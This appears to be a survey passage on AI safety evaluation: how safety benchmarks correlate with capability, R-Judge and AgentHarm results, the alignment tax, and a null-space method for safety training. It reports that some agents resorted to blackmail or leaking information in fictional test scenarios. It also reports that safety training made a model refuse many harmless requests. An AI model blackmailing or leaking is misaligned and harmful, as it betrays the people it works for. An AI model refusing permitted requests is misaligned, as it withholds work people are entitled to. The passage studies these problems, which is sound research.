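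A safety test can have a low correlation with general capability and still be a bad test, since random scores would have a correlation near zero. If a test measures a real danger, a high correlation can be encouraging, because the danger should shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues conclude that, in that case, safety researchers should work on problems that greater scale will not solve.

### An audit of newer models working as agents

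In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Agents are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers measured general capability with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and MMLU depended on which metric the researchers applied to the same labels. It was +0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct labels on safe records and on unsafe ones, but only +0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records labelled correctly. More capable models were therefore better mainly at identifying unsafe records.

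R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that calls every record unsafe catches all of them. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, its score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{2\times 0.527}{1.527}\approx 0.690$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, just as a refusal rate gives no credit for answering a harmless question.

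The result depended on the number of models as much as on the metric. Across 18 models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of +0.02 with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Across only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and declining harmful work. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model result was unstable, because leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

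AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models in the audit, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but it labelled only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records correctly. Some of its apparent safety may come from being unable to finish the tasks, which is also a problem in tests of base models.

Wang and colleagues then compared capability with three other outcomes. More capable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60 among 20 models). They behaved worse in fictional scenarios where an agent could resort to blackmail or leak information (−0.44 among 21 models), but this correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the test to 40 models. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was +0.08 among 21 models and +0.34 among 41. The confidence intervals for both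 changes include zero, so it is unclear whether newer models follow a different pattern.

A model's developer seemed to matter more to its safety than its capability score did. Among models from the same developer, the correlations between capability and safety differed in sign and averaged −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Models from different developers could differ widely in safety even when their MMLU and GPQA scores were similar. These figures are rough because each developer contributed only a few models, but they fit the pattern among the 7B chat models, where Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat differ mainly in what their developers trained them to do.

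### When one model changes

A test can track capability across many models and still measure something else when one model changes. Calibration is a clear case. A well-calibrated model that is 70% sure of its answers is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of prediction errors, mixes calibration with accuracy. For the answer a model chooses, with confidence $c$ and a share $p_c$ of correct answers at that confidence, it splits into two parts:

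$$\text{Brier score}=\mathbb{E}_c\big[(p_c-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_c\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for calibration error alone. Ren and colleagues therefore consider the Brier score misleading for comparing models, though it can work for comparing calibration methods on a single model. They also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Tuning seems to have made calibration worse without making calibration error much more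 correlated with accuracy.

TruthfulQA scores are also usually higher in more capable models, but in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), additional safety tuning raised them with almost no change in capability. Across four already-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, while MMLU scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points. The models may have become better at rejecting myths, or they may only have become more likely to prefer cautious answers, which are often the true ones in this test.

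### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of general ability during safety training the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}};D_{\text{eval}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}};D_{\text{eval}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $D_{\text{eval}}$, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after safety training. A positive tax is a loss, and a negative one is a gain.

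Comparing a tuned model with its pretrained version captures every effect of tuning, including those unrelated to safety. On MMLU, the first Mistral Instruct scores about 4.7 points lower than its pretrained model, while Zephyr scores about 1.3 points higher. Neither developer aimed its tuning at safety, so these differences don't show how safety training affects capability. The effect of safety data is easier to see when researchers train matched copies of a model, as Bianchi and colleagues did with LLaMA 7B. Adding up to 2,000 safety examples had almost no effect on their capability tests, but it made the model refuse many harmless requests.

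Adding safety data to pretraining can also slightly lower capability scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with alignment data in their pretraining scored 2 to 4 points lower on average after DPO. MMLU and IFEval scores stayed about the same, while some reasoning scores fell. The original pretraining mix had been heavily tuned for several of these tests, so replacing part of it with almost any other text might have lowered the scores.

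Safety and capability can also fall together. In *SafeSeek* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on helpfulness data lowered the share of harmless answers on AdvBench from 94.5% to 89.8% and the GSM8K score from 72.5% to 71.3%. A method that tries to locate the parts of the network responsible for safety kept these scores at 93.8% and 72.3%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

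### Keeping safety updates away from general skills

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to remove the tax by restricting how safety training may change the parameters. Part of each layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix of weights, $W$. The researchers ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and collected the inputs to each such matrix as the columns of another matrix, $K$. If safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$, and $\Delta K=0$, then

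$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K=WK$$

and the outputs for those examples stay exactly the same. Changes with this property lie in what mathematicians call the null space of $K$.

To find it, the researchers computed how much the inputs vary along each direction and kept only the directions with almost no variation, as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. They then multiplied every safety gradient by $\hat U\hat U^{\top}$, which removes the part that would affect the general examples. This resembles erasing the refusal direction, but it acts on parameter updates instead of activations.

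Suppose the inputs have two dimensions and the general examples vary only along the first. The projection turns an update of $(5,2)$ into $(0,2)$. For a mathematics prompt with input $(3,0)$, the original update would change the output by $5\times3=15$, while the projected update changes it by 0. For a harmful prompt with input $(3,4)$, the projected update still changes the output by $2\times4=8$. The method can therefore teach a refusal only through directions that the general examples barely use.

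During training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and was rewarded for those that the classifier Llama Guard 4 judged safe. The researchers used about 11,000 prompts and no KL penalty. They started from models that were already tuned, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, so they measured any loss of general capability from additional safety training, not from turning a base model into an assistant.

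The table compares the null-space method with other training methods. "Fulfilled" is the percentage of SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled. W-DOOR is a weighted version of the split loss that Zhao, Cai and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO, and BFPO is a preference method that also trains on general data.

| Added training | Llama 3: fulfilled | MMLU | GSM8K | Qwen2.5: fulfilled | MMLU | GSM8K |
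|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.15 | 63.79 | 75.44 | 41.88 | 71.71 | 81.65 |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 89.08 | 60.47 | 59.97 | 41.21 | 71.66 | 80.21 |
| DPO, safety labels | 14.83 | 57.78 | 62.55 | 40.91 | 71.35 | 80.67 |
| W-DOOR | 30.46 | 62.50 | 71.11 | 15.00 | 70.25 | 57.85 |
| BFPO | 29.73 | 63.98 | 78.32 | 34.31 | 71.72 | 83.85 |
| Null-space method | 16.81 | 63.64 | 76.42 | 19.54 | 71.74 | 81.96 |

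DPO with safety labels made Llama 3 refuse far more harmful requests, but lowered its scores by 6 points on MMLU and 13 on GSM8K. DPO with helpfulness labels lowered its GSM8K score by 15 points and also made it much less safe. Giving up safety therefore did not improve capability, at least on these tests. DPO changed Qwen2.5 very little on any measure, so its small capability loss may only mean that the training had little effect. W-DOOR made Qwen2.5 considerably safer but lowered its GSM8K score by almost 24 points.

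The null-space method roughly halved the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled. It left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged, and the small gains on GSM8K are within the margin of error. At least one other method had a lower SORRY-Bench rate for each model, but on HarmBench the null-space method reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5. Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval fell by about 3 points, its largest loss on the seven general tests.

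Niu and colleagues also trained versions without the projection. Without a KL penalty either, the models became safe but lost much of their general ability. Adding the penalty protected that ability but made the safety training much less effective. The projection avoided most of this conflict. Computing it from 2,000 general examples instead of 500 preserved more general ability but made the models less safe, because safety training could then use fewer directions. The protection is also approximate, since the method treats directions with very little variation as if they had none, and it directly covers only skills that resemble the sampled examples.

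None of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison measures false refusals, so the null-space method could increase them without the comparison showing it, just as the safety examples increased them in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment.
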